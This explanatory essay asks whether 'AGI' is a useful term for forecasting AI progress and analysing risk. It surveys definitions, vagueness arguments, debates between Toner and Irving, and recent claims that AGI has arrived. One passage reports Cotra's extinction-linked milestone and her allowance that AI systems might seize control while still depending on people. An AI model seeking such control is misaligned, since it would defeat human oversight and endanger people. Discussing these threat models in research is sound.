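# Is "AGI" a useful term for forecasting AI progress and analysing AI risk?

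## What the term means and what is disputed about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies say it is their goal, forecasters predict when it will arrive, and much writing about AI risk treats its arrival as the point where the gravest dangers begin. But people use the term to mean quite different things, and by 2026 some who follow AI closely had concluded that it does more harm than good, while others still defend it.

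The "general" in "AGI" contrasts with "narrow". A narrow AI system does one job, such as reading postcodes or filtering spam. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, only played chess. A general system can take on many kinds of task, including tasks its builders never prepared it for. This breadth is usually called generality, and it comes in degrees.

### Where the term came from

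The founders of AI research in the 1950s wanted machines that could do more or less anything a mind can do. By the late 1990s, most of the field was working on single tasks, which frustrated some researchers. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist interviewed in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, sees the new term "AGI" as their attempt to return to the original goal.

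The earliest known use predates that movement. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, wrote of "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future weapons and the balance of power. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes his description of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need a human mind. The term spread by another route. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative and asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel explains his objections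 to the existing term "strong AI". Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built a very strong chess player, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. He also liked that the new term echoed the "g factor", the general factor that psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But he had doubts about "general", since every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

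Goertzel told Luke Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that his motives were to find money and collaborators for his own projects and to build a community. At a first workshop in 2006, he found that many researchers shared the ambition but had kept quiet about it to protect their reputations. He kept the new field neutral about method so that people who favoured logic, neuroscience or mathematical theories of learning could all belong. This probably partly explains why the term is so loose, since it began as a way to unite camps too varied to share a strict definition. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the label was "a pejorative" that cast everyone else's work as trivial, even though research on games and other single tasks later helped the whole field progress.

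Superintelligence, which people often conflate with AGI, means AI far more capable than people in most or all fields. The early AGI researchers expected machines to pass the human level and keep improving. "The human level is an arbitrary point", Goertzel says in George Musser's September 2026 piece, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Musser distinguishes breadth from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but extremely narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complains in the same piece that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence or something about consciousness.

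### Four families of definition

Definitions of AGI run into the dozens, but most of them fall into a few families according to what they measure.

The largest family of definitions looks at performance across tasks. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale with five levels: "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". They also distinguished narrow systems from general ones. An "Emerging" general system does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, over a wide range of non-physical tasks. Most earlier uses of "AGI" correspond to "Competent". Scientific American points out that the proposal did not specify which tasks to test, or how many of them make a system general. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have since tried to fill part of that gap. They list ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning,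 attention and social cognition, and propose to test AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education on the same tasks. The resulting profile shows what share of people the system beats on each faculty. The threshold for AGI could still vary widely. One of their hypothetical systems beats the median person on all ten faculties and another reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, and a forecaster would surely give those two systems different dates.

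Other definitions are based on economic output. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had earlier proposed a similar "employment test", which measures the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The charter gives no rule for deciding what counts as "most", though its definition sounds more concrete than a list of mental faculties. It could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and it isn't clear whether plumbing and nursing count. A system that produces excellent work only under constant supervision would also fail to meet the definition, because it isn't autonomous. OpenAI now relies less on the idea of AGI. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new statement of principles puts more weight on present concerns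 than the charter did, although OpenAI's *Our principles* still refers to working with "other AGI efforts".

François Chollet, an AI researcher, rejects both approaches. He argues that skill at a task proves little if a developer can produce it with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition accounts for the range of tasks the system can learn, its prior knowledge, the experience it needs, and how much the new tasks differ from what it has already met. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on Chollet's tests, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand. The latest test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts a system in small game-like environments it has never seen and counts the moves it needs to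 solve them. An AI system passes when it needs no more moves than people do, averaged over a private set of environments. The paper calls this an "opinionated" choice. The test does not penalise a system for expensive computation between moves, so the definition still leaves open which kind of efficiency matters.

Some definitions instead require humanlike inner workings. Pennachin and Goertzel described a program that governs itself and has "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions". Someone who holds this view can accept every result from the tests that other definitions rely on and still deny that a system is AGI, because those tests measure what it does rather than its inner workings. Most later researchers moved away from the idea. In their 2008 work on defining machine intelligence, Legg and Marcus Hutter thought such criteria too narrow, since a machine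 might reach the same goals through processes no human mind uses. Burnell and colleagues likewise measure only what a system can accomplish.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones (2026) examines DeepMind's scale, Chollet's efficiency measure and a third proposal that borrows its tests from psychology, and concludes: "These are not three estimates of one quantity. They are three quantities." This seems right, so we shouldn't expect better measurement to bring the definitions together. Two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

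### Jaggedness

For a long time, the differences between definitions didn't matter much in practice. People imagined AI improving from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee and then a person, or from preschooler to PhD. If it had, a single system would have met most of the definitions at about the same time.

AI's progress has been jagged, meaning that the same system can be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. The writer Jasmine Sun, in *agi (disambiguation)*, notes that AI discovered new proteins before it could count the letters "r" in "strawberry". An older version of this observation is Moravec's paradox, from 1988, which holds that what is hard for people is often easy for computers, and the reverse. Robots' continuing trouble with laundry and doorknobs also changed the meaning of AGI. Mitchell recalls that common definitions dropped physical tasks and kept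 only cognitive ones, then narrowed again to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

*The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses why jaggedness came as a surprise. In people, many of the abilities that the definitions mention go together. Someone who can pass a bar exam can usually also learn a new job and remember last week's meeting, so nobody had much reason to say which of these abilities "general intelligence" meant. AI systems can have some of them without the others. The post adds that people are jagged too, but don't notice because they judge by their own abilities. Some psychologists would go further. Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities, and some of those abilities trade off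 against each other. For instance, a young child learns flexibly but plans badly.

Jaggedness also makes benchmarks harder to interpret. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems with each other or with people. Passing a hard exam is decent evidence that a person has abilities the exam did not test, but as Mitchell warns, it is much weaker evidence for an AI system, and it is no evidence if the questions were in the training data. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private test questions, independent checks, and several differently built tasks for each faculty.

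### What Toner and Irving disagree about

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that it is time to give up the term "AGI". She grants that, although it always referred to a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, it was useful for indicating a general direction while real systems were far from all of them. Now, she thinks, the best systems already meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. One speaker may use "AGI" for a chatbot with access to tools, another for AI that could run a civilisation alone, and a third for a conscious machine, without noticing that they mean different things. She calls the term "actively anti-helpful" because it allows this confusion.

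Helen Toner objects to "AGI" because it sounds like a technical term with a settled meaning, not because it is vague. In an earlier essay, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, she preferred "human-level AI" partly because it sounds vaguer and so prompts listeners to ask what it means.

Critics of the term disagree about when it stopped being useful. Toner puts the date as early as 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, because ChatGPT was plainly general, unlike earlier systems. The LessWrong post agrees with her conclusion but picks November 2025, when its author judges that AI began to do real economic work. The dates differ because one rests on a definition based on generality and the other on a definition based on economic work, which lends some support to Toner's view that the term is no longer useful.

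Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher known for his work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, took the other side in posts on X on 6 June 2026, arguing that all sensible definitions of AGI still refer to something in the future. He accepted that AGI lacks two properties people often claim for it. In his view, it is not crisp, meaning that it has no boundary on which informed people would agree in nearly every case, and it is not risk-relevant, meaning that crossing it would not by itself markedly change the chance of some specific harm. Though he hedged his case with a "probably", he thinks the term is still useful because AI has advanced very fast and generality is part of the right explanation of why.

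Neither Irving nor Toner believes that AGI marks a clean line. They do disagree about whether present systems have reached even the low end of the range of definitions, and the answer depends heavily on what Irving means by "sensible". Toner counts the definitions that serious people actually use. Anyone who excludes the weaker ones as not sensible will find that present systems have yet to meet the rest, but this is partly because the weaker ones were excluded.

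They also have different uses in mind. Toner names two: saying that things will change abruptly at some point, and saying that AI still has a long way to go. For an abrupt change she recommends naming the specific milestone, such as fully automated AI research, and for a high ceiling she recommends "superintelligence", which is just as fuzzy but still far enough off to point at. Irving's use is explanation, which is on neither list. Her replacements could be excellent for her purposes and still leave his untouched. (A critic may of course answer that the word "generality" would do for his purpose without "AGI".)

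### Three jobs for one term

People want to use "AGI" to predict progress, identify dangers, and determine when to make a decision. Each use requires something different of the term, so much of the argument is easier to follow if one asks which use is meant.

A term helps predict AI progress only if it refers to something that affects the speed or direction of that progress. It does not need a precise boundary to do this. An economic historian can explain a country's growth by its industrialisation without being able to say which year the country became industrial. Irving's defence of "AGI" relies on this kind of explanation, so it depends on whether breadth is part of what has made AI advance so quickly.

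A milestone helps locate danger only if it is linked to a particular harm, and most definitions of "AGI" have no such link. At New Year 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and tries to avoid the word "AGI", offered a milestone that does. She called it a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems together with the chips, power plants and robots they would need to go on copying themselves if all humans died. She chose it for its bearing on extinction, since AI systems that killed everyone before reaching that point would also destroy themselves. Even this milestone covers only one danger, and she allows that AI systems might seize control earlier, while they still depended on people for physical work.

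A trigger for decisions has to be acceptable to people who have reasons to disagree about whether it has been met. One such trigger is in OpenAI's charter, where the company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition, but OpenAI and a rival could argue for a long time about whether it had been met. Sun recounts a report in The Information that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used a much more measurable test, AI systems able to generate $100 billion in profits. Accountants could apply that test, but it would measure almost nothing about what the systems can do or whom they might hurt, and a highly dangerous system that made no money would never meet it.

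A term can therefore do one of these jobs well and fail at the others. Irving accepted that AGI is neither crisp nor risk-relevant, so he in effect defended the term only for the first job. Showing that "AGI" works badly in a contract clause or as an alarm does not refute him. But even if his defence succeeds completely, it gives nobody a reason to write the term into a law.

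## How a vague term can point in a clear direction

Irving answers the complaint that AGI has no boundary by describing a drive from Los Angeles to the Bay Area, the loose name for the cities around San Francisco Bay. People disagree about where the Bay Area begins, but a driver leaving Los Angeles doesn't need to settle this, because every place they might mean lies to the north-west. The passengers don't have to choose between San Jose, Oakland and San Francisco until near the end, and then they may well argue. Irving thinks the arguments about "AGI" are like this, so he takes their growth as a sign that AGI is near.

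A LessWrong post of January 2025, *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, had already used a similar example. Friends who live far from New York can easily agree to go there on holiday. They might prefer different airports, or want to drive, but they all know the general direction. As the trip gets closer, they discover that some meant the state and others the city, then that some meant Brooklyn and others Broadway, and eventually they argue about which seats to book. Someone already in Times Square needs a more specific destination than "New York".

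Toner pictures the same thing as a cloud in which each point is a definition of AGI. From far away, an arrow aimed at any one point is aimed roughly at all of them, but from inside the cloud, the points lie in every direction. Real clouds also look less vague from a distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* (2003) notes that a cloud that looks sharply bounded from the ground has thousands of droplets at its edge that are neither clearly part of it nor clearly outside it.

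All three use the same picture but draw different conclusions from it. Toner thinks AI is already inside the cloud and wants to drop the term. The LessWrong post treats the dispute as evidence that AGI is very close, and says the term has lost its meaning for that reason. Irving agrees about the evidence but keeps the term because he thinks AI hasn't met any sensible definition yet.

There is some tension in Irving's position. The term "AGI" gives less useful direction as AGI gets nearer, so if he is right about the dispute, the term is becoming less useful for that purpose. This doesn't refute his defence, because he mainly wants the term for explaining progress. A passenger on the outskirts of San Jose can still explain the last five hours of driving by saying that the car was heading for the Bay Area.

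### The ratio of spread to distance

The vagueness of "AGI" matters less when its definitions are close together compared with how far away they all are. If w is the width over which the definitions are spread and D is the distance to the nearest one, the ambiguity that matters to someone heading towards them is about w/D.

San Jose, at the southern end of the Bay Area, is about 550 kilometres from Los Angeles by road, and San Francisco is about 80 kilometres further. A driver leaving Los Angeles who names only "the Bay Area" as the destination leaves 80 kilometres open on a trip of at least 550, so w/D is about 0.15. In Gilroy, a town 50 kilometres short of San Jose, the same 80 kilometres give a ratio of 1.6. The Bay Area is the same size as before, but where in it the driver will stop is now the main uncertainty about the rest of the trip.

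The same calculation works in years. Suppose AI comes to meet the various definitions of AGI over a span of five years. Thirty years before it meets the first, the wait is between 30 and 35 years, depending on the definition, so w/D is 5/30, or about 0.17. Three years before, the wait is between 3 and 8 years, so w/D is 5/3, or about 1.7, and the longest wait is more than two and a half times the shortest.

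The contrast is greater once forecasting error is included. Someone who expects AGI in thirty years, give or take fifteen, would gain little by choosing between definitions that would be met five years apart. For someone who expects it in three years, give or take one, that five-year gap is much larger than the uncertainty in the forecast. *What Is the Value of Vagueness?* (Lanius, 2021) quotes a related point from Wittgenstein, that it is hardly inexact to leave out the last metre when giving the distance to the sun.

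The ratio is the wrong measure for some purposes. Two companies whose contract ends "when AGI arrives" could have five years of payments at stake, whether AGI is three years away or thirty.

A vague destination can still give a clear direction while it is far away. San Francisco and Oakland are about 13 kilometres apart across the water, but seen from Los Angeles their directions differ by less than two degrees. A driver coming from Los Angeles doesn't have to choose between them until San Jose, where the routes split to either side of the bay. Likewise, in 2005 people with quite different ideas of AGI could sensibly have worked on the same broad question of how to keep a very capable machine under control. Now someone who fears mass unemployment and someone who wonders whether AI systems deserve moral consideration need to do different work, even if both say they are preparing for AGI.

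Toner measures distance in "concept-space", meaning how different a future system would be from present ones. She suggests "superintelligence" as a replacement term, but takes no position on how many years away it is. Faster progress would shorten both w and D in years, so their ratio would stay about the same, though the confusing period would end sooner. As AI approaches superintelligence, that term should become less useful in the same way. One reader who replied to Toner thinks this has already begun, and sees "weird, bad and misleading definitions" of superintelligence starting to appear.

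### What a word without a boundary can convey

Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, replied to Irving on X with two ideas from philosophy, the paradox of the heap and family resemblance. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, states the paradox starting with ten thousand grains, which certainly make a heap. Taking one grain away from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, but repeating that step enough times implies that a single grain is also a heap.

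The same paradox applies to AGI. On a definition based on performance, a system that matches people at ten thousand varied cognitive tasks is surely AGI, and losing one task would hardly change that. But if we keep removing tasks, we eventually reach Deep Blue, which only played chess. Deep Blue is clearly not AGI, even though nobody can name the task whose removal made the difference. This answers the crude objection that a term without a boundary distinguishes nothing, but it doesn't answer Toner, who accepts that "love" and "justice" are useful despite being fuzzy.

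Wittgenstein argued that no single feature makes chess, football and patience all games. They share overlapping similarities, as relatives do, which he called family resemblances. Definitions of AGI may be related in this way, which would be a harder problem for the distance argument than the heap is. Heaps are compared on a single scale, the number of grains, but Égré points out that a word like "intelligent" also leaves open which qualities count and how to weigh them against each other.

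A vague word can be useful even to people who don't mean quite the same thing by it. Parikh (2021), in *The Sorites paradox, Fuzzy Logic, and Wittgenstein's Language Games*, gives an example in which Ann asks Bob to find her topology book among her 1,000 books and tells him it is blue. Ann would call 250 of the books blue and Bob would call 300 blue, but they agree on only 225, so they would disagree about 100 books. Without the clue, Bob would look through about 500 books on average. With it, he starts with the books he considers blue. There is a 90% chance that Ann's book is among them, in which case he needs about 150 tries. Otherwise he goes through all 300 without finding it and needs about 350 more. The average is 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 650 = 200 books, which is 300 fewer than without the clue.

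In the unlucky tenth of cases, however, Bob looks through 650 books and would have done better with no clue. The computer scientist Kees van Deemter argues in *Vagueness Facilitates Search* that hearers can protect themselves by remembering that the word is vague. In his story, a thief has stolen an emperor's diamond, and a dying witness says that the thief, one of 1,000 eunuchs, is tall. If the emperor takes "tall" to mean above average, he orders a search of 500 men. If the witness meant something looser, the thief may not be among them, in which case finding him will take a search of 750 men on average. The emperor would do better to search the clearly tall men first and then the doubtful ones, or to search from the tallest down.

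This supports Toner's complaint that people treat "AGI" as if it meant a single clear thing. A listener who assumes that everyone shares his definition is like the emperor with his private cut-off.

Neither example shows that vagueness itself does any good. If Bob had shared Ann's exact idea of blue, he would have needed only about 125 tries. Lanius accepts that people communicate successfully in vague words, but thinks they do so despite the vagueness. He adds that what really helps the emperor is that height comes in degrees, which would still be true if "tall" had a sharp cut-off. Green and van Deemter (2019), in *The Elusive Benefits of Vagueness*, tried to separate the two in experiments, and report that the benefits of vagueness for hearers are "proving to be elusive". Lipman (2025), in *Why is Language Vague?*, proves that in a standard model, where speaker and hearer want the same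 outcome, some precise language always does at least as well as a vague one. (He takes this to show that something is wrong with the model, since every human language is full of vague words.)

Lipman only sketches what is probably the best case for having used a vague word like "AGI". Contracts often ask for "appropriate care" because the parties can't foresee every situation, and an exact rule could bind them in cases it doesn't fit. In 2002 hardly anyone foresaw that a machine might pass professional exams well before it could learn a job. A field that had committed to one exact test then could easily have chosen one that a fairly narrow system would later pass. This defence weakens as people learn which abilities machines can have without others, because they can then write better definitions.

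### Claims that hold on every definition

We can say true things with a vague word without first making it exact. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), Kit Fine defended the rule that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making its words exact. Philosophers call this approach supervaluation, and each way of making the words exact a sharpening. Suppose a patch of colour is on the border between pink and red. Some sharpenings make it pink and others make it red, so neither "it is pink" nor "it is red" is true on every sharpening. But "it is pink or red" is, because the patch counts as one or the other wherever one draws the line. In a passage quoted by Parikh, Fine calls this rule a principle of "non-pedantry", on which "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means".

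A forecaster who said in 2005 that AGI was more than ten years away didn't need to define the term. No system in 2015 matched people across most cognitive tasks, outperformed them at most paid work, or learned new skills as efficiently as they do, and none plausibly had worries and feelings of its own. The forecast was therefore true under each of these definitions.

The same sentence no longer passes in 2026, when serious people say that AI has already met some of the definitions. The ratio w/D explains the change. When the five-year span in the example is thirty years away, the choice of definition affects whether AGI will arrive "within T years" only if T is between 30 and 35. When the span is three years away, the definition matters if T is between 3 and 8, which is the range people most want forecasts for.

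The claim "AGI would let an employer replace most of its office staff" is different, because its truth depends on the definition. It is nearly true under the definition in OpenAI's charter, provided the system costs less than the staff. Under Chollet's, it could easily be false, because a system might learn unfamiliar tasks from as little experience as a person needs and still be very expensive to run. A machine with its own worries and dispositions, as Pennachin and Goertzel imagined, might be bad at office work. So the claim fails the test, and it would have failed in 2005 as well. When AGI is far off, the dates at which the different definitions would be met are close together relative to the wait, but the consequences of meeting them still differ. Much writing about AGI concerns its consequences, and that writing has always needed to specify which kind of AGI is meant.

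Irving's claim that all sensible definitions still refer to the future has the same form as Fine's rule, with "sensible" in place of "admissible". The rule doesn't determine which definitions to admit, so we can't use it to tell whether Irving is right.

### Whether dispute shows that AGI is near

Dispute about AGI is evidence that AGI is near only if there would be less of it were AGI far away. A comment under the New York post turns this into a formula. Let P be the probability one gives to AGI before considering the dispute. Let V be the chance of seeing such a dispute without AGI, divided by the chance of seeing it with AGI. Bayes' rule then gives a new probability of P / (P + V(1 − P)). (The comment also claims that the result falls as P rises, which is backwards.)

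The comment is about whether AGI has arrived, but the formula works equally well for whether it is near. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that AGI is near. If dispute is a tenth as likely when AGI is far away as when it is near, V is 0.1 and the probability rises to 71%. If dispute is nearly as likely in both cases, with V at 0.8, the probability rises only to 24%.

One critic under the post joked that people also disagree heavily about what the Second Coming will look like, so it must be upon us. Under the formula, someone who starts with a one in a million probability that it is, and generously sets V at 0.1, ends up at only about one in 100,000. The starting probability for AGI is much higher, so the size of V is what matters.

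Publicity is one reason to think that V is fairly large. After ChatGPT appeared, a term used by a few specialists came into general use, and a large group will disagree about a term more than a small one, whatever the technology can do. Money is another reason. Lipman's result about precise language assumes that the speaker and hearer want the same thing. When they don't, the speaker may gain by being vague. A company raising funds would like AGI to sound close, its partner may have a contract that depends on what counts as AGI, and each can choose a convenient definition. This could happen even if AGI were thirty years away, as long as investors believed it was closer. People were also arguing about the term when AGI was clearly remote. Scientific American reports Bryson's complaint about how researchers used the term when it was new.

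The dispute over AGI attracted more people because AI systems had become good, so the publicity is some evidence that AGI is near. But anyone can examine the systems directly, and once they have, the existence of a dispute probably tells them little more.

What people argue about can help show why they are arguing about AGI so much. If publicity alone were the cause, the arguments would mostly be among people who don't know what current systems can do. If money were the cause, people's views should follow their financial interests. If the cause were that AGI is near, informed people with nothing to gain should agree about what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Toner lists claims by serious people, from April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, that AGI already exists, while others put it a decade or more away. It is hard to imagine that argument in 2005. Some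 of these people may have a stake in the answer, and some may disagree about the systems themselves, but their disagreement is better evidence for Irving's view than the amount of argument is. I think it is at most moderate support for the view that AI has reached the near edge of the cloud.

Even so, the dispute is weak evidence about when AI will meet the most demanding definitions of AGI. Another commenter defines AGI as AI that builds Dyson spheres, vast structures around a star that capture its energy, and sees no reason to expect such an AI soon just because other people are arguing. The reply in the thread is that the dispute is evidence about the average meaning of the word, and about other meanings only if they are close to that average. This reply assumes that the meanings cluster around a single peak.

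### How large the cloud is

The distance argument depends heavily on the five-year span in the arithmetic, which was only an example. If AI met the definitions over thirty years instead, w/D would be 1 even from thirty years away, and people could expect to wait 30 to 60 years. "AGI" would never have been much use for predicting when AI would meet the definitions. Jaggedness makes a wide cloud more likely, since it lets AI meet one definition long before another. Those who used the term in the 2000s mostly expected smoother progress, so they may have been right that the ratio matters but underestimated w. A wide cloud would also weaken Irving's inference, because the dispute would start at the near edge and could go on for decades before AI reached the definitions he considers sensible.

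Definitions of AGI also vary along more than one dimension. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, grade systems by how well they perform and, separately, by how broad they are. A system that is excellent at a few tasks is ahead on performance, while one that is mediocre at thousands is ahead on breadth, and there is no obvious way to say which is closer to AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find that definitions of AGI rest on "incompatible values and assumptions". If so, some of the people who disagree about AGI have different goals in mind rather than rough versions of the same one.

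Égré distinguishes vague words from ambiguous ones. The possible exact meanings of a vague word like "tall" are close to each other, such as taller than 185 centimetres and taller than 186. An ambiguous word like "bat" has unrelated meanings, the animal and the thing one hits a ball with. Definitions of AGI based on performance, paid work and learning are more like the meanings of "tall", though they are further apart. The difference between these and definitions that require consciousness is more like the difference between the two meanings of "bat", because a system could pass every test of ability without being conscious, and a conscious machine could fail most of them.

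The distance argument can't cover definitions of AGI that require consciousness, because progress towards other definitions need not be progress towards those. Similarly, a traveller who wants to reach the village of New York in Lincolnshire, England, gets no closer by flying to Manhattan. Starting from further away wouldn't make "New York" a clearer instruction, and we would still have to ask which one the traveller meant. The argument works best for definitions based on what a system can do, and even there only roughly. In 2005, nearly all of those definitions required far more breadth than any existing system had, so "AGI" did give a direction then. Whether it still does depends on how many of those definitions AI has since met.

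## Whether existing systems already meet some definitions

In June 2026, Irving claimed that AGI is still in the future by every sensible definition. By then, people had been announcing its arrival for over a year, and more did so in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Aguilera Briones points out that those who say AGI is here and those who say it is decades away often argue from much the same evidence. Whether Irving was right depends on what each definition requires and whether anyone has shown that a system meets it.

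### Claims that AGI has arrived

The economist Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's o3 AGI when it came out in April 2025. His test, which didn't rely on a benchmark, was for readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had really expected AGI to be. That is a reasonable check on shifting expectations, but it covers only what a person can ask in a chat window, and a system can answer those questions very well without being able to hold down a job. Milan mentions Cowen's verdict in the post *AGI considered harmful* and thinks the term is too badly specified to be useful, because AI is already superhuman at many things and far below people at many others.

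Another wave of claims came in December 2025, when the policy analyst Dean Ball said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter. Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) attributes the excitement to updates to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which began to finish complex tasks more reliably and with far less supervision. Enthusiasts thought the improved system could do almost any work on a computer. They may have been right, but their evidence came from programming, where AI companies had concentrated their efforts. Because AI abilities are jagged, it is risky to infer from programming how well a system does other work.

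The novelist Robin Sloan argues that language models are already broad enough to count as AGI. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced in January, he says that every earlier landmark system was trained for a particular purpose, whereas language models turned out to do far more than they were trained to do. He concludes that "generality has been achieved". In *Winter Garden*, Sloan also imagines someone taking a laptop connected to the models of 2026 back to the OpenAI researchers who had just published a paper on language models, some time before ChatGPT. He has no doubt that they would call what they saw AGI.

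A month later, Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, withdrew his earlier view that "AGI" was a distraction. Part of his case was a forecast that a hundred copies of Claude working together would be far more capable than the AI agents of 2025, which he found mostly unimpressive.

The claims about Astra got much more attention because they came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. At the launch, he said it was not unreasonable to believe that the AGI era had begun. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a claim about how people will later divide up history. On this reading, Astra might begin the AGI era without passing any test of AGI, just as the first smartphone began the smartphone era even though it lacked most of what phones do now. But Brockman also told an interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

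Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, was blunter. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* quotes his post on X, which mentions the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips that trained Astra, says "AGI has arrived", and promises 400,000 more chips. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he had already declared it once that year, based on the popularity of AI agents. Neither man offered a definition or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, so nobody can say what would have shown them to be wrong.

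By November people were arguing about superintelligence instead, the term Toner had recommended because it still referred to something well in the future. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude, and Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk did not name the model he meant or give specific evidence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. One reader, quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), answered that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training. LeCun's examples are mostly physical, so they count against the claim that a definition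 has been met only if that definition includes physical skills, which most recent definitions of AGI leave out.

### Three ways of grading a system

"Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023) grades a system "Competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "Expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" if it reaches the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. A general system must perform at a given level on most tasks to earn that grade, so excelling at one task isn't enough, and a system can still earn a grade despite doing very badly at one task. The paper rates Deep Blue "Virtuoso" among narrow systems. It rates ChatGPT "Emerging" among general systems and places no general system at "Competent" or above.

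They called that lowest level "Emerging AGI", so on their scheme a kind of AGI existed in 2023. The missing list of tasks makes it harder to say which level Astra belongs to. A system that beats the median skilled adult on 60 out of 100 tasks would be "Competent". If someone then added 30 tasks that it fails, such as remembering a colleague's preferences for a year, the same system would succeed on 60 out of 130, or 46%, and drop back to "Emerging".

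In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a fixed list of abilities to test for AGI, which they define as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based the list on the theory that psychologists most often use to classify human mental abilities. It has ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and vision, and each contributes up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

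On this scheme AGI means a score of 100%, and a system that can't form lasting memories can't score above 90%, however good it becomes at everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues treat very long inputs and search tools as workarounds that hide such a gap. Their score is much more definite than the grid, but it comes from tests made for people. Because AI systems' abilities are jagged, those tests are a weaker guide to their other abilities than they are for people.

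Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, by Burnell and colleagues, gives a system ten separate scores, so a missing long-term memory would appear as one very low score instead of taking a tenth off a total. Its human comparison group would also show how far ordinary adults fall short of perfect scores. But the paper profiles only hypothetical systems, so it describes a way to test the claims about Astra without applying it.

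### Astra against the older tests

On 10 September 2026, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, published a comparison of Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The society admits at the start that no test is generally accepted.

Some of the tests require a body, such as Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee. Others would take years, such as the robot student test, in which a machine enrols at a university and earns a degree. Nilsson's employment test would require trying a system in many jobs. Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation, is much easier to run, but the AGI Society still relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for it. The AGI Society also relies on such evidence for the Lovelace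 test, in which a system must create something that its designers can't explain.

The comparison includes a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. Marcus cited the list in his reply to Huang. The tasks range from following a new film to making a Nobel-worthy discovery, and success at eight would count as strong evidence of generality. But hardly anyone could do eight of the ten, so a system could fail this test and still match people across most cognitive tasks.

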